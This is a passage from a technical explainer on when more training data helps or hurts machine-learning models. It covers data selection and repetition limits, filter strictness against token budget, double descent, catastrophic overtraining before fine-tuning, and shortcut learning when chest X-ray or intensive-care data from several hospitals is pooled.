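Selection can remove redundant examples as well as bad text, because many good examples repeat what the model has already learned from others. Novikov's model, in which a learner masters each situation the first time it appears, can be used to calculate how much this repetition matters. If the k-th most common situation appears with probability proportional to 1/k², the error falls as one over the square root of the number of randomly chosen examples.

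After a million random examples, the learner's error is about 0.07%, but it has seen only about 1,380 different situations. One example of each would have reduced its error just as much, whereas 1,380 random examples would have left it at about 1.9%, 27 times as high.

With four times the pool, 4 million examples, the learner meets about 2,760 situations and the error halves. The error now halves each time the number of examples kept doubles, which is a steeper curve than random examples can give. This requires a way to identify redundant examples and a pool that grows faster than the selected set, so the share kept falls, in this case from 0.14% to 0.07%. A filter that always keeps the same percentage of the pool lowers the curve but does not change its slope. Real data sets do not come with labelled situations, and the model leaves out generalisation, so the actual savings are much smaller.

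Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested selection on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. They trained the network on a tenth of the 50,000 training images, then used it to score how informative the remaining images were. One of their three measures was entropy, which is high when the network is unsure of an image's category. They added the most informative images to one training set and the least informative to another, retraining the network after each addition.

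When each training set held 30% of the 50,000 images, the network trained on informative images was 10.2 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on the other set. To reach 88.2% accuracy, the other set needed about 21,500 more images than the informative set. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, removing images from the full set. With half the images left, the network trained on the set that had lost its least informative images was 6.6 points more accurate.

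Picking the most informative images regardless of category worked better than picking equal numbers from each category, because some categories are harder and need more examples. When picking the least informative images, an equal split worked better.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network may not improve when it gets more data. Their results support a narrower claim, that a good subset beats a poor one of equal size and can match a larger poor one. Testing whether the poor images do harm would require adding them to the good ones. The removal experiment comes closest to this test. Accuracy fell slowly as the least informative images were removed, so those images were helping a little.

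The study also compares the best images with the worst, whereas training without selection uses a random mixture, which would presumably score somewhere in between. Random subsets can do surprisingly well. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model on random portions of a collection of news articles, and about 30% of the data was enough for about 90% of the accuracy reached with all of it. A selection method that keeps 30% of a data set and loses little accuracy therefore has to be compared with a random subset of the same size before the result can be credited to the selection.

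### How often a model can reread the same text

When a filter keeps 2% of a corpus and the training budget exceeds the text that remains, the model has to train on the same text repeatedly. The value of selection then depends on how much a second or tenth pass improves the model.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 language models to find out. One of their comparisons used a model of 8.7 billion parameters. Trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, it ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than when it read 178 billion different tokens once. Gains continued up to about 16 epochs and then faded quickly. The researchers summarise this in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

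effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))],

where U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first. The constant 15 comes from their experiments.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 10 | 10 × U | 7.8 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 40 × U | 14.9 × U |
| No limit | | 16 × U |

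Under the formula, training for four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, but no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times the original corpus. The formula overestimates the value of very long runs because it can only level off, whereas the loss of some models in the experiments began to rise again, for instance in runs of 44 epochs. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites earlier work in which repetition began to harm larger models after fewer epochs.

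Program code can supplement a small text corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with code without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and then training on everything four times, which should work about as well as having eight times the original text.

Text that a model reads only once also helps protect it from overfitting to text that it rereads. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) mixed a small set of German text into a large supply of English. Across more than 2,000 training runs, which also covered other languages and subjects, models could reuse the scarce text 15 to 20 times before their loss on it began to rise.

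Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of repetitions was lower. They repeated mathematics, code, encyclopedia articles or medical text between one and seven times within a large body of web text. Mathematics did best at around five repetitions and the other three at fewer. Text that the model predicted well, with low loss, tolerated the most repetition (a correlation of −0.94 between the loss and the best number of repetitions). The amount of scarce text hardly mattered.

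Li and colleagues also explain a disagreement over model size. If the amount of text is fixed, a larger model memorises it sooner and should be trained on it fewer times. If the text grows in proportion to the model, as it does when developers scale up, the best number of repetitions rises slightly. A developer can therefore find a safe number of repetitions on a small model and use it for a larger one, provided that both train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

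Some developers already repeat good data instead of training on a wider range of text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of highly rated web text, for a total of 2.28 trillion. Earlier work by the same team found that this can beat a single pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training for four epochs worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new data.

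Training examples can be repeated fewer times in fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) adapted open models to four business tasks with a few thousand examples each. After about two epochs, the loss on held-out examples rose and the models became worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every experiment, but the limit remained about two epochs.

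### The best filter depends on the token budget

Because a strict filter gives better tokens but fewer of them, it should win with a small budget and lose with a large one. An invented example shows where the change comes. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 billion tokens, and a developer can choose between three corpora:

- the strict filter keeps 100 billion tokens, each worth 3 unfiltered ones
- the loose filter keeps 400 billion, each worth 1.8
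- no filter keeps all 1,000 billion, each worth 1

The value of a training run is the effective data from the formula above multiplied by the value of each token. The next table gives this value in billions of unfiltered tokens, with the number of epochs in brackets.

| Token budget | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | **300** (1) | 180 (0.25) | 100 (0.1) |
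| 1,000 billion | **2,330** (10) | 1,750 (2.5) | 1,000 (1) |
| 4,000 billion | 4,470 (40) | **5,590** (10) | 3,720 (4) |
| 20,000 billion | 4,800 (200) | 11,110 (50) | **11,770** (20) |

The strict filter still leads after ten epochs because its tokens are much better. By 40 epochs it has almost reached its limit of 4,800, and the loose filter has overtaken it. With the largest budget, unfiltered data is best. The formula leaves out the damage from very many epochs, so in practice the loose filter and then unfiltered data would take the lead earlier.

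Sedova and colleagues found the same pattern. They ranked the pages of a DataComp-LM corpus with DataComp-LM's classifier, treated the best 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the scarce, valuable text, and mixed it with the rest of the corpus. The best 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens. After that the best 10% did, and at 30 billion tokens its loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1%. The best 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so if it made up a tenth of the training mixture, a model would read it about 115 times in a run of 30 billion tokens.

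The test favoured strict filtering because it measured loss on the text used as the classifier's examples of good pages, but the broader selection still did better. The models had at most 805 million parameters, so the budgets at which one selection overtook the other do not carry over directly to larger models.

### Training on the unfiltered web

In the invented example, using no filter works best once the budget is large enough. The researchers who ran the September experiment hold a similar view of large models, based on *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). For that paper, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto at Stanford made five filtered versions of a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl. The mildest filter kept 50% of the tokens, a copy of the rules behind an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1%. They trained models of different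 sizes on each version until the loss stopped improving or their compute ran out, then measured the average loss on three other collections of text.

The raw crawl gave the worst results at low compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on it than on text from any of the four milder filters, however long it trained. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw crawl overtook all five filtered versions after enough training.

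The DCLM-Baseline version had only about 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse only because it was too small. Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The raw crawl and the milder filters still gave better results when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

Large models benefited even from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original crawl. This raised the final loss of the 15-million-parameter model but lowered that of the 330-million-parameter model, except with the largest addition, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. A scrambled page about France still contains "Paris" near "capital", which is information a large enough network can use.

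They also derive a condition for a filter to help. For a given question, let p be the share of relevant training examples that support the right answer. Let r be the fraction of the wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of the right examples that it keeps. In their simplified model, filtering lowers the loss on that question by

−ln(p + (1 − p) × r).

If half the examples are right and the filter is five times as likely to keep a right example as a wrong one (r = 0.2), filtering lowers the loss by 0.51. If 95% are right, the same filter lowers it by only 0.04. A filter so strict that it removes most pages on the subject can easily keep a smaller share of the right examples than of the wrong ones, which makes r greater than 1 and raises the loss. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy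 questions, they found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. That puts p at about 94%, so filtering out errors would lower the loss only slightly.

The result depends heavily on the size of the crawl and the compute used for training. With a billion-parameter model, training on the raw crawl overtook training on data filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one epoch when the crawl had 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. A larger crawl therefore needs a larger model and more training before filtering stops helping. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest run in their own comparison, and 10,000 times the 10^26 that Kaplan gives as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.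 The estimate extends a line fitted to pools of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be far off. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

Their finding also casts doubt on the common practice of choosing a corpus by training small models on each candidate. *DataDecide* (2025) measures how often such trials identify the corpus that performs best at a billion parameters. These trials can favour too strict a filter if the ranking of corpora changes between the small model and the large one, as it did in the Stanford experiments.

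Public corpora allow a rough estimate of which filters suit today's largest runs. The table uses the last section's two options for a run of 10^26 operations, which are to train a model sized by the 20-token rule on 18 trillion tokens or a smaller model of 100 billion parameters on 167 trillion.

| Corpus | Size | Epochs for 18 trillion tokens | Epochs for 167 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 14 | 128 |
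| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 5 | 44 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.2 | 11 |
| RefinedWeb rules on the DataComp-LM pool | about 31 trillion | 0.6 | 5 |
| The whole DataComp-LM pool | 240 trillion | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The larger model would train on DCLM-Baseline for close to four epochs, which does almost no harm, so its developers can still use a strict filter. The smaller model would have to train on the same corpus for 44 epochs, which is about where the models of Muennighoff and colleagues began to fail, so it needs a looser filter or text from other sources. Developers who train small models on a great deal of text therefore have the strongest reason to accept pages that a strict filter would reject.

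## Training samples that raise the test error

More data can raise the test error even when every new example is correct and comes from the same source as the test. This can happen to a model that can barely fit its training data, and to a language model that is fine-tuned after very long pretraining. The harmful additions described so far, by contrast, had an obvious defect. Banko and Brill's program learned from labels that were often wrong, and some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models were trained on the same text dozens of times.

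### A regression with a hundred coefficients

The simplest case is least-squares regression, which predicts a number from d measurements by multiplying each measurement by a coefficient and adding up the products. The coefficients are the ones that give the smallest sum of squared errors on n training samples. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied the case where the measurements are independent random numbers, the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus random noise, and the training and test samples come from the same distribution.

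With fewer samples than coefficients, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, ends at the set with the smallest sum of squares if it starts from zero. Nakkiran gives an approximate formula for the resulting error when d is large. An exact one follows from a theorem by Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Suppose the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1 (the signal strength) and the noise has variance s. The expected excess error, which is the squared error on new samples beyond the unavoidable s, is

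(1 − n/d) + s·n/(d − n − 1) if n is below d − 1,

s·d/(n − d − 1) if n is above d + 1.

For values of n in between, the expected error is infinite. The next table gives the expected error for d = 100 and s = 0.25.

| Samples | Signal not yet learned | Error due to noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 5.94 | 5.99 |
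| 105 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 135 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error falls until about 49 samples, rises steeply, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Someone with 50 samples needs 135 to get a lower error. Between 75 and 125 samples, the fitted formula is worse than always answering zero, which has an excess error of 1.

The noise determines how wide the harmful range is. For large d, the formula puts the low point before the peak at about n = d(1 − √s), and the error returns to that level at about n = d(1 + √s/(2 − √s)). Nakkiran's simulation used 1,000 coefficients and a noise variance of 0.01, so the error starts to rise at about 900 samples and is back to its earlier low by about 1,050. Without noise, the excess error falls steadily to zero.

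Statisticians knew about this peak long before deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists earlier papers that show it in the learning curves of linear classifiers, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades, to the physicist Manfred Opper.

### Why the fit is worst when samples and coefficients are equal in number

A regression with one coefficient and one sample shows the problem. Suppose the true coefficient is 1, the measurement is 0.1, and the noise adds 0.5. The outcome is then 0.6, and the fitted coefficient is 0.6/0.1 = 6. The noise of 0.5 causes an error of 5 because fitting divides it by the small measurement. Adding a second sample, with a measurement of 2 and a noise of −0.5, brings the estimate to 0.76, because least squares gives the larger measurement far more weight.

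With 100 coefficients, each sample can be represented as an arrow in a space of 100 dimensions. The first 50 samples span 50 of these dimensions, so on average half of the 51st arrow's squared length lies outside them. For the 95th arrow, only about 6% lies outside the dimensions spanned by the earlier samples. The program still has to fit that sample exactly, and it can do so only by dividing the sample's noise by the length of the small part that lies outside. At 100 samples, exactly one set of coefficients fits, and it reproduces all the noise.

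With 50 samples, by contrast, many sets of coefficients fit the samples perfectly, and the program ends up with one whose coefficients are small. With 200, no set of coefficients fits every sample, so the noise in different samples largely cancels out.

The harm therefore comes from the fitting procedure, not the samples. Discarding 45 of 95 samples would cut the expected excess error from 5.99 to 0.76. This is wasteful, but it shows that extra data need not raise the error if some of it can be discarded.

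### Translation models trained on 4,000 and 18,000 samples

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same behaviour in neural networks. A network has no simple count of coefficients to compare with the number of samples, so they defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples it can fit with almost no training error. Effective complexity grows with network size and training time. They hypothesised that test error behaves unusually when effective complexity is close to the number of training samples.

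The clearest case of more training data raising the test error is in machine translation. "Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) reports results for six-layer transformers of many sizes, each trained for 80,000 updates to translate transcripts of TED talks from German into English. The researchers added no errors to the translations. For a range of sizes, networks trained on 18,000 samples did worse on new text than networks of the same size trained on 4,000.

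Plotting test loss against network size shows why. The curve for 18,000 samples is mostly lower than the curve for 4,000, but fitting more samples takes a larger network, so its peak occurs at a larger network size. A network that is easily large enough to fit 4,000 samples may be barely large enough to fit 18,000, which puts it near the peak.

In image recognition the result was milder. When some CIFAR-10 labels were deliberately made wrong, small convolutional networks within a certain range of sizes did no better with four times as many training images. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, the peak in test error is "smaller and easy to miss" without added label errors.

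Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by one of the paper's authors, illustrates the idea by fitting polynomials to a few points. A polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to reach every point does worse because it is "barely overfitting" the data.

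### Regularisation as a remedy

The usual reply is that a well-run project would never train a model in this way. Regularisation is the general name for methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. In regression, the standard one is the ridge penalty, which chooses coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients.

A larger λ keeps the coefficients smaller, so the program no longer has to fit the noise exactly. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, in the regression described above, more samples never raise the expected error if λ has its best value. For any number of samples, that value is d·s divided by the signal strength, which is 25 in the example with 100 coefficients. By a standard large-d approximation, the excess error is then about 0.64 at 50 samples,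 0.41 at 95 and 0.18 at 200, so the peak of 5.99 is gone and the error is lower at every other sample size too.

The guarantee also holds for any λ above the best value, which is useful because nobody knows s in advance. In practice, people choose λ by testing several values on data kept out of training. The paper reports that a well-tuned penalty also removed the peak in convolutional networks and in another type of classifier. But it includes a counterexample with unusual data, in which the noise depends on the measurements and extra samples raise the test error even with the best λ.

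Stopping training early works in much the same way, because training ends before the network memorises the noise. "Deep Double Descent" reports no case in which more data hurt a network whose training stopped at the best moment, although its authors knew of no reason why this could not happen. They trained the translation networks to the end and without dropout, a common form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training.

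*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists double descent's practical irrelevance among the objections to studying it, and notes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. Its absence fits the smooth learning curves that Hestness and colleagues found. The theory also predicts this absence in pretraining, where developers use at least 20 or so tokens per parameter and the model can't come close to memorising the corpus.

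Adding training samples is more likely to raise the test error when the data set is small, for example in a study with about as many patients as measured variables, or when someone trains a network on a few thousand examples until it makes no mistakes on them. If the test error rises after samples are added in such a case, the first thing to try is a stronger regularization penalty or a shorter training run.

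### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuned models

Language models have a separate problem that does not show up in ordinary pretraining curves. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* using OLMo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining). They fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using a public set of conversations, Anthropic-HH, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

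Springer and colleagues found that a language model kept improving with more pretraining text, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Its results fell to the level of the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit to the fine-tuned model. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only 2% to 3%.

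The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and depended on the task. When the same checkpoints were taught to answer questions about images, their scores on that new skill kept improving with longer pretraining, but their scores on some older skills, such as everyday physical reasoning, fell.

A version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid the problem, because the large model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the small one declined at roughly 2,500.

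### Why more pretraining might make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of a given size to a model's parameters does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise raised the loss on web text more in models that had trained for longer. As training went on, the loss after the noise first fell, because the models improved faster than they became fragile, and then rose once the growing fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning on mathematics, program code and question answering gave a similar pattern when the learning rate was the same for every model.

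The paper uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen. In the model, a simple network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². If noise of variance γ² is later added to every parameter, the same feature adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the network's width. Learning the feature therefore lowers the error overall only if σ is greater than 2dγ².

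With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2. A feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.25, and the noise adds 0.10 back. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the error by only 0.01, and the noise adds 0.02, so a network that stopped training before learning it would have a lower error after the disturbance. Long pretraining mostly adds such weak features.

Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage because it keeps the parameters closer to their starting values, but the model may then learn the new task less well. In the experiments on small models, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, and in several cases the loss on web text still rose with very long pretraining.

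### Replications and the role of the learning rate

Several groups have since found similar fragility. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examined how far fine-tuning runs drift apart after a small disturbance. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable, but could make OLMo checkpoints less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) also found that later checkpoints forget more during fine-tuning, but attributes this more to the pretraining learning rate than to the amount of text. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the base model. In simple settings, training with a learning rate of η cannot settle where the curvature of the loss is much greater than 2/η. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore allows the model to settle at a minimum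 ten times as sharply curved, where a small change to the weights can raise the loss much more.

The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Its estimated sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, when both sharpness and forgetting jumped. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters. More forgetting does not always make the finished model worse, since the longer-trained model starts from a higher level.

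The two explanations are hard to separate in OLMo-1B because its later checkpoints had both more training text and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues partly addressed this in their small models by lowering the rate to zero at the end of every run, and the models trained on more text were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the experiment does not fully rule out the learning rate as the cause.

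Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, whose authors include several of the original team, tested remedies for the sharpness itself. They start from an approximation for small changes:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature.

Halving the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters cuts forgetting to a quarter, and halving the curvature cuts it in half. Sharpness-aware training lowers the curvature by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which roughly doubles the computation per step. In models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after standard training but only 0.1 after sharpness-aware training, at the same loss on the code. Beyond a certain point, further pretraining made the standard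 models more fragile, which did not happen with the sharpness-aware models even in the longest runs tried.

Shortening the period of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting. The base model's loss was lowest when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training, but the models that forgot least had a period of 5%, the shortest tested. Choosing a recipe by pretraining loss alone can therefore produce a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

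A developer may not need sharpness-aware training throughout pretraining. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method to train it on another 50 billion. The resulting model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics than one trained on those last 50 billion tokens with the standard recipe. It also degraded 40% less when they compressed its parameters to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run.

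The most serious objection to the idea that extra pretraining spoils a model comes from Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on two instruction data sets and saw the decline under ordinary fine-tuning. Then they changed only the transition. For the early steps, the model trained on a mixture,

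loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. Performance now held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the best single result on one of the two data sets, Tulu, came from the last checkpoint. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also reduced the decline. The additional pretraining had therefore given the model something useful, which an abrupt switch to a narrow data set destroyed. This remedy requires pretraining data, which people who download a finished model often do not have.

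### How often overtraining matters

Overtraining is probably a problem more often than double descent, because the standard remedies for overfitting do not reliably prevent it and it does not show up in the base model's scores. However, the firm evidence for a net decline comes from small models, and the decline was a few percent.

Very large models trained by the 20-token rule are far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B got worse. Small models built to be cheap to run are closer to it. The smallest Llama 3 had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the hypothetical model of 100 billion parameters trained with 10^26 operations would have about 1,700. It is uncertain whether these ratios are high enough to make a model worse, because the threshold may depend on the learning-rate schedule and the fine-tuning method as much as on the ratio. A developer can check by fine-tuning several late checkpoints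 and comparing the finished models, since fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

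## Adding data from other hospitals and other websites

Extra data usually comes from a new source. A hospital that has used all its own X-rays has to add X-rays from other hospitals, and a larger web crawl includes more websites. Even if the new examples are correct and numerous enough to avoid double descent, they may make the model worse because they differ from the data it will be used on, a difference called distribution shift. Combining sources can also create a misleading pattern that neither source contains on its own.

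### How pooling creates a false clue

Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 chest X-rays, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own small mark on every image. A shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with a certain disease and in 8% of those without it. These numbers are invented.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (2%) | 2,200 (11%) |
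| Patients without it | 8,000 | 9,800 | 17,800 |
| Diseased, with a shadow | 1,600 | 160 | 1,760 |
| Healthy, with a shadow | 640 | 784 | 1,424 |
| Chance that a shadow means disease | 71% | 17% | 55% |

All pictures from the same hospital carry the same mark, so within hospital A or hospital B the mark doesn't help identify who is ill. But in the pooled data, 91% of the diseased patients have A's mark, compared with 45% of the healthy ones, so A's mark becomes evidence of disease.

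A model trained only on A's pictures learns to diagnose the disease whenever a picture shows a shadow. If shadows look the same at B, it finds 80% of the sick patients at both hospitals. A model trained on the pooled data can use the shadow and the mark together. It then diagnoses the disease when a shadow appears with A's mark, because the chance of disease is 71%, but never when a shadow appears with B's mark, because the chance is 17%. It still finds 80% of the sick patients at A but misses all 200 at B.

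The pooled model is still more accurate overall, at 93.8% compared with 90.7% for the model that uses only shadows. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favours the shortcut. The shortcut also reflects the true odds, since a shadow at B is usually harmless. It fails when a missed case is worse than a false alarm, or when disease rates change. If an outbreak raised B's rate to 20%, the pooled model's accuracy there would fall from 98% to 80%, while the shadow-only model would score about 90%.

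### Chest X-rays from four data sets

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in four public collections of chest X-rays, which differ widely in how common each disease is.

| Data set | X-rays | Pneumonia | Fluid in the lungs (edema) | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 243,000 | 6.8% | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.4% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
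| ChestX-ray8 | 113,000 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The researchers trained a convolutional network on one data set, then on that set plus a second one, and tested both networks on unseen X-rays from both sources. They did this for 12 ordered pairs of data sets and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"), making 108 comparisons in all. In each comparison they divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups, called worst-group accuracy.

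Adding the second data set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). The added X-rays came from one of the two hospitals in the test, so the larger training set resembled the test more closely. When Compton and colleagues kept the pooled set no larger than the original, the share of comparisons in which accuracy fell rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more X-rays.

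The errors fit the shortcut explanation. Guessing the diagnosis from the hospital alone would be right for sick patients where the disease is common and for healthy patients where it is rare. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the others. A network could also tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert X-rays from ChestX-ray8 and PadChest X-rays 99.6% of the time using only the central 8 × 8 pixels, so cropping out a mark in the corner would not help much.

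For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added data set than in the original, as in the invented example. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on clues about the hospital when the disease is easy to spot.

One remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease is rarer, until the disease rates match. In the invented example, hospital B would keep its 200 sick patients and only 800 of its 9,800 healthy ones. The mark would then favour neither diagnosis, but B would lose nine-tenths of its pictures. Balancing ChestX-ray8 with MIMIC-CXR for pneumonia would mean discarding about 81% of ChestX-ray8.

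Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but it also beat training on a single data set in only 33 of those 45. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded data. Overall, the balanced pool did worse than the single data set in 27% of comparisons, and in 16% when the amount of training data was held equal.

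The 43% probably overstates how much the networks lost their ability to recognize disease. Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, both worse than chance. When a disease is rare, a network with one fixed cut-off predicts "healthy" for most patients, and adding a data set with even fewer cases makes it do so more often. A separate cut-off for each hospital might catch some of the missed patients without retraining. Compton and colleagues also note that a 2018 study of two hospitals found that pooling improved average accuracy. Both results can hold at once, as in the invented example, where the pooled model was more accurate overall but useless for the sick patients at B.

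### Choosing which hospital to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, ask when a hospital should take data from others at all. Their starting point is that a new source brings more examples and more distribution shift at the same time. Suppose that n₁ training records lie at a distance δ₁ from the patients the model will treat, and that one adds records at distance δ₂ until there are n in total. If distances simply averaged, the pool's distance would be

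(n₁/n) × δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × δ₂.

If 1,500 records are at a distance of 0.1 from the target and 4,500 more are at 0.5, the pool's average distance is 0.4. Real measures of distance do not average this simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that the pool still moves away from the target when the new source is far enough from it. A greater distance raises the theoretical upper limit on the error, but it does not necessarily raise the error itself, because the extra examples tend to reduce it.

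They measured the balance on records from 12 intensive-care units in the United States. The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The score was AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC needs no cut-off, so it avoids the difficulty with the X-ray study.

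The effect of adding one hospital's data to another's varied widely. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Data that worked well as a replacement for the target hospital's own data also tended to work well as an addition to it (a correlation of 0.47).

Trying every combination of hospitals would take too many training runs, so Shen and colleagues looked for a cheap test:

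1. Take records from the target hospital and from a candidate hospital, including whether each patient died.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell which hospital a record came from.
3. Average the probability of "candidate" that it gives to the candidate's own records. If the average is about 0.5, the two hospitals look alike. If it is near 1, they are very different.
4. Add the candidates with the lowest scores first.

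For hospital 199, a model trained on its own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant ones lowered it to 0.826. Adding a random mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict which hospitals' data would help, although the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%.

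The test is a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it explains about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals. It ranks the candidate hospitals but doesn't show whether even the closest match is similar enough to be worth adding. The differences at hospital 199 are also small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died, though Shen and colleagues averaged over 25 runs.

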